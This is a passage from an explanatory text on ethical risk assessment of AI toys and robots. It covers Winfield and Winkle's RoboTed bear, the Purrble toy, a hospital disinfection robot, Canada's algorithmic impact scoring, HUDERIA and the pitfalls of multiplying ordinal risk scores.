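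Efficiency may even contribute to the growth. When a service becomes cheaper to run, companies can offer more of it. Economists call this the rebound effect. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* concludes that data centre operators tend to respond to efficiency gains by adding capacity. Google's figures are consistent with this but do not prove it, since demand for AI might have grown as fast without the savings. If the bear's requests become ten times cheaper, the company can let it chat ten times as often, which cancels the saving.

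In November 2026, the IEA projected that the world's data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, double the current level (Kitson, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, 2026). The projection is based on governments' stated policies (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). If consumption doubles while emissions rise by 70%, each kilowatt-hour will produce about 15% less carbon dioxide than it does now. Emissions will still depend on where the computing is done. The agency expects natural gas to supply about 60% of data centres' electricity in the United States, renewables to supply about 70% in the European Union, and coal to supply nearly half of the electricity for AI data centres in China.

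A million bears would use 2.6 gigawatt-hours, about one part in 380,000 of that global total. Almost any single product looks negligible on this scale, so the assessor should again rate the practice as well, by considering what would happen if every toy, speaker and kitchen appliance held conversations through a data centre.

### How ethical assessments treat these harms

Ethical risk assessments have so far done little to quantify environmental harms. Winfield and Winkle's environmental entries for their imaginary bear cover materials, repair and recycling, but not electricity or computing, although the bear's chatbot runs in the cloud. *Future Intelligent Autonomous Robots, Ethical by Design. Learning from Autonomous Cars Ethics* (Dodig-Crnkovic, Holstein and Pelliccione, 2021) gives environmental sustainability one row in a long table of requirements, and that row mentions energy only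 as an issue that designers must address.

Brief entries like these can still improve a design, because a team does not need a carbon figure to see that it should make the battery replaceable. They are much less useful when two good aims conflict. Running a small model inside the bear would keep the child's words at home and reduce the use of data centres, but every toy would need a more powerful chip. To know which design is better for the environment, the team would have to estimate the impacts of both the chips and the data centres.

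The ISO standards explain how to carry out a life cycle assessment but set no limit on the result. Mistral also followed a method for "frugal AI" from AFNOR, the French standards body. Product law is stricter about hardware. The European Union already makes producers of electrical goods, including toys, pay towards collecting and recycling them. From February 2027, its battery rules are due to require that owners can remove and replace most portable batteries themselves. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption and show this to regulators on request, but a toymaker that builds on the model has no right to see it.

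## What does a complete assessment look like?

The talking bear in the earlier sections comes from a complete published assessment, which begins with a specification and ends with a rather different design. Winfield and Winkle call the toy RoboTed. They modelled it on Teddy, the robot companion in Steven Spielberg's 2001 film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, but limited its abilities to what a company could plausibly build. Two years later, in *Ethical Risk Assessment for Social Robots*, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise and then applied the same procedure to Purrble, a toy that families could already buy.

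### RoboTed's specification

The bear has five functions:

1. It learns its owner's face and name, and turns its face towards her.
2. It responds to hugs and tickles.
3. It tells stories, and the child can interrupt to ask a question or hear a part again.
4. It sings songs and encourages her to join in.
5. It acts as a child minder, so that parents elsewhere can watch, listen and speak through it.

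RoboTed connects to the internet over Wi-Fi. A cloud service recognises the child's speech and runs the chatbot, while the bear synthesises its own voice. Its eyes are cameras, and motors in its arms and legs let it shuffle and crawl like a baby. The 2022 version adds touch sensors, which the bear needs to respond to tickling but which were missing from the original list.

Assessors need this much detail because many hazards come from a single part or function. A bear that could not crawl would be less likely to trip anyone, and a bear that never learned faces could not upset a child by failing to recognise her. The bear already has almost everything the child minder function needs, including cameras, a way of hearing the child and an internet connection. A toymaker could add this function very cheaply, but it is the only one the assessors later rejected.

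### Thirteen hazards

Winfield and Winkle found 13 hazards, of which two were physical, five psychological, three related to privacy and security, and three environmental. They rated four of the risks high, eight medium and one low. The table below lists nine of the 13.

| Group | Hazard | Risk | Level | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Tripping | Someone falls over the bear as it crawls | Medium | A crawling sound that people can hear |
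| Psychological | Addiction | The child plays obsessively and neglects her family | Medium | Explore a "needs to sleep" function |
| Psychological | Deception | The child believes the bear has feelings for her | Medium | A chatbot that avoids language suggesting feelings |
| Psychological | Over-trust by the child | She cannot tell whether her parents are listening | High | A signal when child-minder mode starts; the parents' own voices |
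| Psychological | Over-trust by the parents | They come to rely on the child minder | High | Remove the function |
| Privacy and security | Weak security | Hackers take over the sensors and controls | High | Strong encryption and good password protection |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy | Thieves obtain pictures and recordings of the child | Medium | Immediate deletion of personal data, in a way auditors can check |
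| Privacy and security | Lack of transparency | Nobody can investigate an accident | High | A secure data logger inside the bear |
| Environmental | Unrepairability | A fault ends the bear's life early | Medium | Replaceable parts, above all the battery |

The remaining hazards are overheating batteries, unsustainable materials, non-recyclable parts, and the "uncanny valley", the fear people may feel when a machine looks almost but not quite alive. The uncanny valley is the only one rated low, because RoboTed does not look human and children are used to teddy bears. Winfield and Winkle still recommended early trials with children, and a cartoon voice if the bear frightened them.

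They say that at least five of the 13 hazards go beyond the list in the 2016 edition of BS 8611: the uncanny valley, weak security, the missing data logs, and the problems with repair and recycling. But they also replaced the standard's four groups with their own, dropping the heading for commercial and financial hazards. Their tables contain nothing about, for example, a bear that recommends the manufacturer's other toys. The tables also leave out unsuitable or dangerous things that the chatbot might tell a child. This second omission matters more for the AI toys that came later.

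### Four decisions that changed the bear

A child might become addicted to playing with RoboTed. She might then neglect her family, and she would be more distressed if the bear changed or broke, for instance if it stopped recognising her. Winfield and Winkle therefore suggested exploring a new function, "RoboTed needs to sleep now", which would limit how long she played.

The ban on sentences that suggest feelings covers only what the bear says. RoboTed would still turn its face towards its owner and respond when she hugged it, and a small child could easily take either as a sign of affection. The sleep function adds to the problem. If the bear tells her that it needs to sleep, she has good reason to think it gets tired, and could easily go on to think it can be sad. Winfield and Winkle do not discuss this conflict. A designer could avoid it by having the bear say, truthfully but less charmingly,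 that playtime is over.

Winfield and Winkle rated the absence of a data log as a high risk, above the theft of a child's pictures and recordings. If RoboTed harmed a child, physically or psychologically, investigators would struggle to find out why without a record of what it had done. Winfield and Winkle therefore proposed an "ethical black box" that records the bear's actions and responses. Because a recorder in a child's bedroom is a privacy hazard, the box would store the data only inside the bear and keep only the last few hours.

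The black box is supposed to help investigate psychological harm as well as physical accidents. A few hours of records are enough to explain why the bear crawled off a table, but far too little to explain how, over six months, a child came to prefer the bear to her friends. A longer record would help an investigator, but it would also expose more data if it were stolen. One compromise would be to keep daily totals, such as minutes of play, for much longer than the conversations themselves.

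Winfield and Winkle removed the child minder function entirely because they feared that parents would come to rely on it. The function also put the child in a difficult position. She might tell the bear a secret while her parents were listening. She might also tell it something she was too embarrassed to tell them directly, hoping they were listening when they were not.

The table includes a milder measure for the child's confusion, in which the bear signals that child-minder mode is on and the child's parents speak in their own voices. Removing the child-minder function would make both changes unnecessary. Some of the other hazards would remain, because RoboTed would still use cameras to recognise its owner and send her speech to the cloud. Parents who want to keep watch can buy an ordinary baby monitor, which may encourage the same over-reliance but is not presented to the child as a friend.

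The published assessment ends here, without a second round for the redesigned bear. Winfield and Winkle say that a team should repeat its assessment throughout a product's life and share the early versions with users once trials begin. A second round might have caught the conflict between sleep and feelings, because it would have started from a specification that contained both.

### Purrble: a real toy with a very simple mind

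Purrble is a small plush animal that is supposed to help children calm down. Adults introduce it to the child as a vulnerable creature that is often anxious. It vibrates with a fast heartbeat, which slows as the child strokes it, and eventually it purrs. The theory is that a child who soothes the toy also soothes herself, and that she will learn to fetch it when she is upset. Earlier studies with families gave this theory some support.

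The toy has touch sensors on its back and sides and a gyroscope that detects sudden movement. Its "AI" is a counter whose total determines how the toy vibrates. For example, a touch on the back adds one point, and turning the toy upside down subtracts 20. The toy can growl and chirp but has no language, cannot move about, and collects no data. It has no network connection, and nobody can change the software after the manufacturer, Sproutel, installs it.

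Winfield and colleagues found 12 hazards. None involved privacy or security, because Purrble has none of the technology that could create those risks. Two were physical. The toy's hard battery pack could hurt somebody if a child threw it, and children who shared the toy could spread disease because its fur did not come off for washing. Three were environmental, the same as RoboTed's. The other seven were psychological, two more than for RoboTed, even though RoboTed has a chatbot, cameras and an internet connection.

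| Psychological hazard | What could happen | Level | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbed relationships | The toy disrupts a home or worsens existing tensions | Low to high, depending on the family | A separate, thorough analysis |
| Dependency | The child becomes more anxious when the toy is unavailable | Medium | Less time with the toy; a battery indicator |
| Over-reliance | People use the toy as a quick fix and ignore deeper problems | Low to medium | Consider other kinds of help too |
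| Nurturing machines | The child feels responsible for the toy | Low | Keep the toy from being too needy |
| Weaker social skills | The child spends less time with people and animals | Medium | Limit use and encourage other company |
| Animal welfare | The toy takes the place of a pet | Low | Treat the toy as only one option |
| Negative symbolism | Others see the toy as a sign of mental illness | Medium | Take care over how to advertise it |

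Dependency is the most awkward of these for a toy meant to reduce anxiety. If the batteries run out, a brother borrows the toy, or the child loses it, she may be more distressed than if she had never owned one. Dependency develops because the toy works well, so a team that looked only for malfunctions would probably have identified the flat battery but not the distress it could cause.

Some of the other hazards are even less direct. Negative symbolism, for example, arises when classmates learn what Purrble is for and tease its owner. It has little to do with how the toy behaves, whereas RoboTed's psychological hazards follow from what the bear does. Winfield and colleagues doubt that a team could easily have found such hazards from BS 8611 alone, and credit their co-authors' backgrounds in fields including psychology, ethics and social robotics.

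It is unwise to compare the two toys' totals, because the longer list may partly reflect the number and variety of people who worked on it. Eleven people wrote the Purrble assessment, and only two wrote the first RoboTed one. The comparison does show that a machine needs very little intelligence to create psychological hazards, since a counter and a vibrating motor are enough if children treat the toy as alive.

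One weakness of the Purrble assessment is its handling of disturbed relationships. They are the only hazard with a rating that reaches high, but the team set them aside as beyond the scope of the study. They may be the most important hazard for foster or adoptive families, whom Winfield and colleagues mention as an example.

The other weak point is that the list omits deception. RoboTed must never suggest that it has feelings, yet Purrble's design encourages a child to believe that it is frightened. Winfield and colleagues remark that users project its apparent emotions onto the toy. That is fair, and people do the same with any doll, but unlike most dolls, Purrble has a heartbeat that speeds up when somebody turns it upside down. The benefit to an anxious child may justify the pretence, but the assessment should then have listed the hazard and given that reason for accepting it. Two of the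 11 authors, Petr Slovák and Nikki Theofanopoulou, had carried out the research behind the toy, so they knew it better than anyone else on the team but may also have been the least likely to see its central idea as a hazard.

### What a late assessment can change

Winfield and colleagues assessed Purrble when it was already on sale, which limited what they could achieve. They could remove RoboTed's child-minding function because the bear was hypothetical and had four other functions. Purrble has only one function, so removing it would have left no product.

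Sproutel could give later models washable fur, thicker padding and a battery indicator, but it could not update toys already sold because their software is fixed, which also protects families' privacy. With those toys, parents would have to enforce any limit on playing time themselves. Winfield and colleagues do not report any changes that Sproutel made in response to the assessment.

The team also relied on the company, Sproutel, for part of the evidence. When they asked about ordinary dangers, such as a child choking on a loose eye, Sproutel replied that Purrble met international toy safety standards and had the certificates to prove it, so the team left those dangers out. Certificates are a reasonable basis for excluding choking hazards, but they would not have helped the team assess the seven psychological hazards.

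Several ratings depended on the toy being new. The risks to pets were low because few people had bought a Purrble, and Winfield and colleagues expected the stigma to grow as more people recognised it. They also noted that its electronics were single-use to save money, and said Sproutel should reconsider this if sales increased. A rating can therefore go out of date even if the product doesn't change. Winfield and colleagues recommend a new assessment if Purrble gains new groups of users, and a review of privacy and security if it goes online or begins to store data.

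### A robot in a hospital

In *Ethical assessment of a hospital disinfection robot*, McGinn, Scott and colleagues (2023) studied the introduction of a disinfection robot to the radiology department of a European hospital. They combined the BS 8611 procedure with an ethics canvas. Winfield was one of the six authors.

An ethics canvas is a sheet of boxes that a project team fills in together. ADAPT Centre's *Ethics Canvas* (2016) has boxes for changes in people's behaviour, for social conflicts such as labour disputes, and for the effects of the project's use of energy, raw materials and staff. Another box covers the damage if the product fails through a technical fault or human mistake. The canvas begins with everyone the project might affect, while *Ethical Risk Assessment for Social Robots* begins with hazards to the person holding the toy. *Applying Ethical Canvas For HRI Applications*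 (2020), an earlier paper on using the canvas in human-robot interaction research, argues that codes of ethics give limited practical help to people who design robots and plan studies with them.

McGinn and colleagues used the canvas first, then the risk assessment.

| Tool | Findings | Proposed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics canvas | 49 ways the robot was likely to affect people with a stake in it; 11 ways its failure or misuse was likely to affect the service | 8 |
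| Ethical risk assessment | 9 risks with a high likelihood of occurring | 8 more |

Not all of the 49 effects are hazards, since a robot can also affect people for the better. Even so, the canvas produced 60 findings and only eight measures, whereas the risk assessment produced almost as many measures as high-likelihood risks. The format probably explains some of this difference. A risk table has a space for a remedy beside every hazard, and assessors are reluctant to leave it empty. The canvas puts remedies in a separate box.

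McGinn and colleagues found the tools complementary. They describe the canvas as a subjective, bottom-up exercise, and the risk assessment as broader, more objective and more top-down. The eight additional measures support this to some extent. But the team had already thought about the robot in one exercise before it began the next, and a second session with the canvas might also have produced new ideas. Reversing the order in another department would help separate the two explanations.

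All 16 measures were proposals, so they show what the exercise suggested to the team, but not whether the hospital changed how it used the robot. Some of the team had also been involved with the technology before the exercise. In *Exploring the Applicability of Robot-Assisted UV Disinfection in Radiology*, McGinn, Scott and colleagues (2021) had already investigated robots that disinfect hospital rooms with ultraviolet light, and the affiliations on that study include Akara Robotics, a Dublin company. As with Purrble, people close to the technology had useful knowledge of it but were perhaps less detached.

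### Other robots, and software without a body

Menon and Rainer observed in 2025 that few comprehensive evaluations of ethical impact exist, and that teams mostly identify ethical hazards in an improvised way, if at all. Their EHAZOP workshop on the robot Ari focused on finding hazards, though the participants then suggested alternative functions that would reduce them.

*Ethical and Societal Challenges Facing Social and Educational Robots* (2025) draws on how children have behaved with KASPAR, a robot that helps to teach autistic children, and describes measures already in use. It covers concerns about privacy, cyberattacks, the robot's autonomy, over-reliance, the dehumanisation of care and the long-term effect on users' social needs. In response, KASPAR's developers emphasised transparency, human oversight and collaboration between disciplines. They can check their concerns against real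 use, which Winfield and Winkle could not do with a fictional bear. However, a team writing about its own robot is likely to dwell on the precautions it took.

People outside the profession can identify many of the same dangers. For *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025), researchers asked community groups about robots intended to improve well-being. The main risks included injury, inappropriate attachment and misuse of personal data, which correspond to three of RoboTed's four groups of risks. Participants also wondered how they would know such a robot was safe, and called for tests on a wide range of people, quality control and built-in protection against inappropriate behaviour. *Who Owns The Robot?* adds that several commercial services and frameworks exist for auditing software, but few cover robots.

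The most thorough recent example for software without a body is the 2026 study of Avola, a program that helps Dutch caseworkers decide on welfare benefits. The study used STPA, and the researchers could map the system because Avola has one job in one city. General-purpose chatbots are harder to assess. Steen (2024) examined several ethical aspects of ChatGPT, including its costs and harms, after millions of people had begun to use it. Steen thought the field was moving so fast that there was hardly time for a proper assessment. An assessor could choose one use, such as helping with homework, but the developer cannot limit people to that use.

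### Would the designers have found these hazards anyway?

Winfield and colleagues conclude that their two case studies demonstrate the value of ethical risk assessment. The studies show that the procedure can generate specific design ideas, and that a team can apply it to a real product as well as an imaginary one. However, none of the three assessments compared its results with those of a design process that lacked one, so it is unclear whether the procedure generates better ideas.

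Some of the measures are ordinary good practice. Even without knowing about BS 8611, a competent engineer would encrypt the connection between a toy and the cloud, and a designer who cared about waste would make the battery replaceable. The stronger reason to use the procedure is that it can lead a team to decisions it would be unlikely to reach by habit. The best example is the decision to remove the child minder, which a company would have reasons to keep because it works, costs little and would probably please parents.

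A fair test would give two teams the same specification and number of hours. One team would carry out an ethical risk assessment and the other would discuss ethics in whatever way it liked. Independent judges would then compare the two designs without knowing which team produced which. The teams would need the same mix of expertise, because Winfield and colleagues attribute the indirect hazards they found to the range of people who took part. It would also help if someone other than Winfield ran the test, since he helped to draft BS 8611 and was an author of all three assessments.

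Even that test would leave out the pressure to sell the product. RoboTed had no customers, so Winfield and Winkle could remove a function without losing sales. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that a toy with every proposed measure might be less marketable, though they think this might not be a bad thing if the toy is unethical. They leave open whether a company that adopted all the measures could still earn an adequate return.

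## How can a harm with no agreed measure be rated?

Winfield and Winkle rated the talking bear's deception of its owner as a medium risk without an instrument to measure it. They acknowledge that there are no agreed measures for hazards such as over-trust or the fear that an almost lifelike machine can cause. Cultural differences make rating harder, since the same behaviour may do less psychological harm to some people than to others. They advise consulting psychologists and users, which gives a team better opinions, but the team still has to turn those opinions into a rating.

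### What the safety formula needs

Safety engineers rate a risk by combining the severity of a harm with its probability. ISO 12100 divides probability into three parts: people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. For a robot arm, an engineer would consider how many hours a worker spends within its reach, how often the arm moves unexpectedly, and whether it moves slowly enough to let the worker step back.

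These parts apply less well to the bear. A designer can estimate how many hours the child will spend with it. But there may be no hazardous event, because a belief that the bear loves her can form over hundreds of ordinary conversations. Her chance of avoiding the harm is close to zero, because the bear deceives only a child who cannot see through the pretence.

Experiments can supply some of the missing probabilities. Kirk and colleagues' trial, for example, estimated how often a warm chatbot leads to signs of dependency. But an assessor can't tell from that estimate how serious the dependency is, or whether it is worse than the theft of a month of private conversations.

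Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, compares rating such a harm with measuring temperature. A sensor can give the temperature of a place as an exact number, but nobody can measure so exactly how far a credit-scoring system discriminates against a group. Assessors can still rank levels of harm from low to very high. Statisticians call such a scale ordinal because it shows that "high" is worse than "medium" but not by how much.

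### One letter for two quantities

The RoboTed tables give each hazard a single letter, H, M or L. Winfield and Winkle describe the letter in the text as the likelihood that the risk will occur, but in the notes under the tables they call it the risk level. These descriptions conflict, because likelihood is only one part of risk. Either way, the tables have no separate rating for severity.

The two physical hazards, tripping over the bear and an overheating battery, are both rated M, so it matters whether M means likelihood or risk. If it means likelihood, the table leaves out that a battery fire could kill a family and a stumble probably would not. If it means risk, the rarity of fires may have offset their severity, but a reader cannot check. Severity clearly influenced the decision to remove the child minder function, but the table does not show how much. With separate columns for likelihood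 and severity, a colleague who disagreed with a rating could have said which one she disputed.

Mantelero finds the opposite gap in a Dutch government model for assessing algorithms. Its users rate how deeply an algorithm would affect the core of a right, but not how likely that effect is.

### Canada's points

Canadian government departments rate their automated decision systems by adding up points. The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Twenty of them, worth 52 points, concern the system's impact, including its effects on rights, health, finances and ecosystems and whether anyone could reverse its decisions. Sixteen, worth 55 points, concern its data. The rest cover the project (22 points), the system (17), the algorithm (15) and the type of decision (8). The score, as a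 percentage of the maximum, places the system at one of four levels. Each level covers a quarter of the scale, from Level I (little or no impact) through Level II (moderate) and Level III (high) to Level IV (very high).

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover consultation and safeguards. A department that earns at least 80% of these points can deduct 15% from its risk score. For example, a system that scores 90 for risk, or 53% of the maximum, is at Level III. If it earns 62 points for safeguards, its score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and it moves down to Level II, but 61 points would earn no deduction. In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps officials manage a workload of claims, the 29 points for safeguards left the risk score of 30 unchanged, although that score was already low enough for Level I.

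Mantelero objects that nobody has given evidence for either the 80% threshold or the 15% deduction. He also thinks the scheme gives too little weight to fundamental rights, which accounted for at most 20 of 126 points in the version he examined, compared with 44 for data management. The Canadian government has since changed the totals, but data management still counts for slightly more than impact. A system that scored the maximum on every impact question and nothing elsewhere would have 52 of 169 points, or 31%, and would be rated as having moderate impact. A real system that harmful would almost certainly score points in other areas too, but the example shows how a combined total can understate impact, which matters most.

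The rule for unknown answers is harder to defend. Officials who don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, since the department gets no credit for a measure it cannot confirm, but for questions about risk it makes a system look safer the less its owners know about it.

### A matrix for each right

Mantelero's own method uses words instead of points and produces a separate rating for each right. An assessor of the bear would rate the risk to privacy separately from the risk to freedom of thought, for example. For each right, the assessor judges four things, each as low, medium, high or very high:

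- **Probability:** how likely the harmful consequences are.
- **Exposure:** how much of the group at risk they could affect.
- **Gravity:** how seriously they would limit people's exercise of the right, with allowance for vulnerable groups.
- **Effort:** how hard it would be to overcome the harm and reverse it.

A four-by-four matrix combines probability and exposure into likelihood, and another combines gravity and effort into severity. A final matrix combines likelihood and severity to give the risk to that right.

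The gravity of a harm and the effort of correcting it need separate ratings because a grave harm is sometimes easy to correct. Mantelero gives the example of a companion robot that uses discriminatory language in a classroom, where a teacher can intervene. If the robot used the same words in a child's bedroom, they might go uncorrected for months, so the effort rating would be higher.

Mantelero prefers a four-level scale partly because it has no middle level, which assessors tend to choose. He wants experts to design the matrices for each case and record their choices. This lets them adapt the method to a toy or a hospital, but two teams could give the same toy different ratings only because their matrices differed.

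### From a formula to HUDERIA

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has taken a third approach. It asked the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, to propose a method, known as HUDERIA, for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*, Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021) suggested starting with a quick calculation that adds three scores for each possible harm.

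| | Scale |
|---|---|
| Gravity | 1 minor or moderate; 2 serious; 3 critical; 4 catastrophic |
| People affected | 0.5 up to 10,000; 1 up to 100,000; 1.5 up to a million; 2 over a million |
| Likelihood | 1 unlikely; 2 possible; 3 likely; 4 very likely |
| Total | Up to 5 low; 5.5 to 6 moderate; 6.5 to 7.5 high; 8 or more very high |

One of their sample entries, "anthropomorphic confusion", is similar to the bear's deception. It covers people who are confused about their dealings with a machine because it seems human. The entry scores 3 for gravity, 1 for people affected and 2 for likelihood, for a total of 6, which is a moderate risk. If a toymaker's bear had the same scores, selling half a million bears instead of 50,000 would raise the total to 6.5 and the risk to high.

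The bands are so narrow that half a point often changes the rating. Leslie and colleagues say that a serious harm that is likely and affects no more than 10,000 people is a high risk, but by their own scores it comes to 5.5, which is moderate. They handle ignorance better than the Canadian questionnaire does. They tell a team that answers "unsure" to a question about the system's setting to find out before going any further.

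Mantelero criticises scoring harm by the absolute number of people affected. If a health service's AI system discriminated against patients with a rare disease that only 5,000 people have, it would get the lowest score for people affected even if it harmed every one of them. He also objects that the gravity scale ties seriousness to duration. On this scale, catastrophic harm is always irreversible and serious harm is always temporary, but a serious harm can in fact be permanent.

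The version that the member states' ministers eventually approved deals with both points. Under the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), assessors consider four variables for each affected group:

- **Scale:** how serious the harm would be.
- **Scope:** how many people it would affect and for how long, including what proportion of a group.
- **Reversibility:** how far those people could return to their earlier situation.
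- **Probability:** how likely the harm is.

This version has no fixed levels and no formula. Authorities or project teams choose whether to use numbers, words or a mixture. This avoids the errors of the 2021 calculation, but each user has to devise a replacement, which may introduce other errors.

### Why multiplying scores goes wrong

Many risk tables multiply a severity score by a likelihood score, and FMEA multiplies in a third score for difficulty of detection. Multiplying ordinal scores can put risks in the wrong order.

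Suppose each severity level is ten times worse than the one below it, so that level s means 10^s units of harm. Suppose each likelihood level is ten times as probable as the one below it, so that level k means a probability of 10^(k−5). The expected harm is the amount of harm multiplied by its probability, or 10^(s+k−5).

| Severity level | Likelihood level | Harm | Probability | Expected harm | Levels multiplied | Levels added |
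|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 100,000 | 0.0001 | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

All five risks have the same expected harm, but multiplying severity by likelihood gives them scores from 5 to 9, with the highest in the middle. It can also rank a smaller expected harm above a larger one. A risk with severity 3 and likelihood 2 scores 6, which puts it above the rare catastrophe in the top row, with a score of 5, even though its expected harm is 1 unit and the catastrophe's is 10.

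Adding the levels solves the problem in this example because the levels are logarithms, and adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the quantities they represent. Leslie and colleagues give this reason for adding their scores, but their scales fit it only loosely. Multiplying the number of victims by ten adds only half a point, so a full point should represent a factor of 100. If "very likely" meant almost certain, "likely" would then mean about one chance in 100, and few people use the word that way. Leslie and colleagues deliberately gave the number of victims less weight than gravity or likelihood, which is a defensible ethical judgement but does not follow from the mathematics.

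Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found faults in risk matrices, the tables that turn frequency and severity into a level of risk. A typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can give identical ratings to risks of very different sizes. Two users can also give opposite ratings to the same risk, because they must judge how severe an uncertain consequence would be.

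A matrix does worst when the severe harms are rare and the frequent ones are mild. Cox showed that in this case it can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. The blog Eight to Late (2009) points out that this pattern is quite common. It would probably hold for the bear, which might say something a little too affectionate every day but very rarely say something that put a child in danger.

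Cox's test compares each rating with the true size of the risk, which nobody can calculate for most ethical harms. A matrix of psychological harms could be just as misleading as a matrix of road accidents, and its errors would be harder to detect. Replacing the numbers with words does not remove the problem, since somebody still has to decide whether a grave but reversible harm ranks above a mild but permanent one. Cox advises using matrices cautiously and explaining the judgements behind them. For the bear, a sentence explaining each letter would probably be more useful than a finer scale.

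### Who decides, who gains and who is at risk

Even a correct figure for expected harm would not show how the harm is distributed among people. Suppose one version of the bear makes a million children slightly sad at bedtime, while another makes a hundred children so dependent on it that they stop seeing their friends. An assessor who adds up the harm might find the two versions equal, although each of the hundred children has a much stronger complaint than any of the million.

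The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that an ethical analysis of risk should cover the relations between the people who decide on the risk, those who gain from it and those exposed to it. A mountaineer has all three roles, but the ethical problems grow when different people have them, especially when the decision-maker profits from a danger to someone who had no say. Hansson and Hélène Hermansson developed this idea into a list of questions, including whether the exposed people benefit, whether they know about the risk, and whether compensation or a different distribution would make it fairer.

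For the bear's recordings, the roles might look like this:

| | Decides | Gains | Could lose privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Yes | Yes, from sales | No |
| Parents | Partly, by buying the bear | Yes, if it keeps their daughter happy | Yes, when they talk near it |
| Owner | No | Yes, from playing with it | Yes |
| Visiting friend | No | Only for an afternoon | Yes |

The RoboTed tables give privacy a single rating of M. Comparing people's roles shows that the risk is harder to justify to the visiting friend than to the family, even though a thief could do much more damage with the family's recordings. Hansson's questions do not measure how much worse an unfair risk is than a fair one, so they cannot replace the ratings, but a team can use them to decide which ratings need a better justification.

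Of the schemes described here, HUDERIA comes closest to this. Its assessors consider each affected group separately and whether the system's effects would be equitable across groups. If a team records a separate rating for each group, it can't hide a serious harm to a few people in an average. But the four variables do not include who chose the risk or who profits from it.

### Rights against benefits

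HUDERIA's assessors also answer a set of "zero questions" about whether a system's benefits outweigh its risks, including whether an existing process would solve the same problem better. Weighing benefits against risks is sensible for most purchases, but it is more troubling when the risk is to somebody's rights. If a bank's system saved a thousand customers a little time but refused loans to a few people because of their ethnicity, most people would not think the time saved was relevant.

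Mantelero deals with this in two steps. Assessors first rate the harm to each right separately, so a good result for one right cannot make up for a bad result for another. Strong data protection, for example, does not make a discriminatory credit-scoring system acceptable. Assessors then apply what lawyers call a balancing test, in which a competing interest can sometimes justify the harm. In his view, saving money on traffic management would not justify tracking drivers in real time. He follows human rights practice in counting a measure as mitigation only if it makes a violation less likely, since making the violation milder would mean accepting part of it. A safety engineer would also count measures that make harm less severe, such as padding on a robot arm.

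Rating each right separately doesn't resolve conflicts between rights. Storing more speech might help the bear learn to understand children with speech impairments, which would reduce discrimination, but it would also put more private data at risk. Mantelero suggests displaying the ratings together on a radial graph, with one axis for each right, so that a team can compare designs. The graph would show the conflict, but the team would still have to choose between the designs.

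Another way to keep benefits from outweighing serious wrongs is to treat some answers as vetoes. Leslie and colleagues call these "prohibitive" risk factors. For instance, they advise a team to stop if it cannot establish that its system would be lawful, whatever the other scores. A veto suits wrongs that no benefit could justify. However, its usefulness depends on how well the list of prohibited things is chosen, and the proposed questionnaire lets a team keep answering after it has triggered a veto.

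Leslie and colleagues also defend their numbers by saying they are only used to set priorities. The total determines how much scrutiny a risk gets, and experts and affected people then examine whether the risk is tolerable. They must confirm even a low score. In the fuller assessment that follows, severity comes first and probability is secondary at most.

This makes a wrong score less dangerous, but it does not fully answer Cox's argument that a matrix's categories are not a sound basis for allocating resources among safety measures. Mistakes at the bottom of the scale are the most serious, because under the approved version of HUDERIA, a team that finds a system's effects insignificant or unlikely can skip the later stages. If that first judgement is wrong, the people who might have corrected it may never see the case. Sending a random sample of low-rated systems for full assessment would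 be safer, and would also show how often the first judgement is wrong.

### When is a risk low enough?

After rating a risk, a team still has to decide whether to accept it. *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* describes two tests that the 2016 edition of BS 8611 offers for this decision. The risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" and no higher than a human operator's.

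In British safety law, a measure is reasonably practicable unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. For physical dangers, an analyst can compare the price of a guard with an official money value for preventing a death. No government has set a value for preventing a child from believing that her toy bear loves her, but the test still works when a measure is very cheap. For example, a toymaker could hardly argue that stopping the bear from saying "I like you" was impracticable.

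An assessor should not count lost income as a cost of reducing a hazard if that income depends on the hazard itself. For example, a manufacturer might argue that a less affectionate robot bear would sell fewer copies. If those lost sales counted as a cost, the test would become weaker as the hazard became more profitable, and manufacturers could justify the features that make children most attached.

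The test also fails to set an upper limit on harm. Software that guesses people's gender from their appearance might do more harm than anyone should accept, even after its designers have made it as harmless as they reasonably can.

The comparison with a human operator provides an upper limit, but the result depends on what the assessor counts. Suppose carers give 1,000 medication reminders a year and get 1% of them wrong. A robot replaces them, gives 10,000 reminders a year and gets 0.5% wrong. The error rate has halved, but the number of errors has risen from 10 to 50. The robot may also cause a harm that the carers did not, such as monitoring the user's face all day. Fewer errors would make up for that only if the assessor was willing to add unlike harms together.

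People may also fear a robot that is no more dangerous than a person. BS 8611 calls for a separate assessment of perceived harm because the perception alone can cause fear and stress. A robot could therefore match a human operator's safety record and still need changes.

The tests can give different results, so a team should apply both. A benefits program that makes as many mistakes as a caseworker passes the comparison with a human, but its risk is not as low as reasonably practicable if a cheap check would halve the errors. A robot nanny could be as safe as its manufacturer can reasonably make it and still be far worse than a babysitter.

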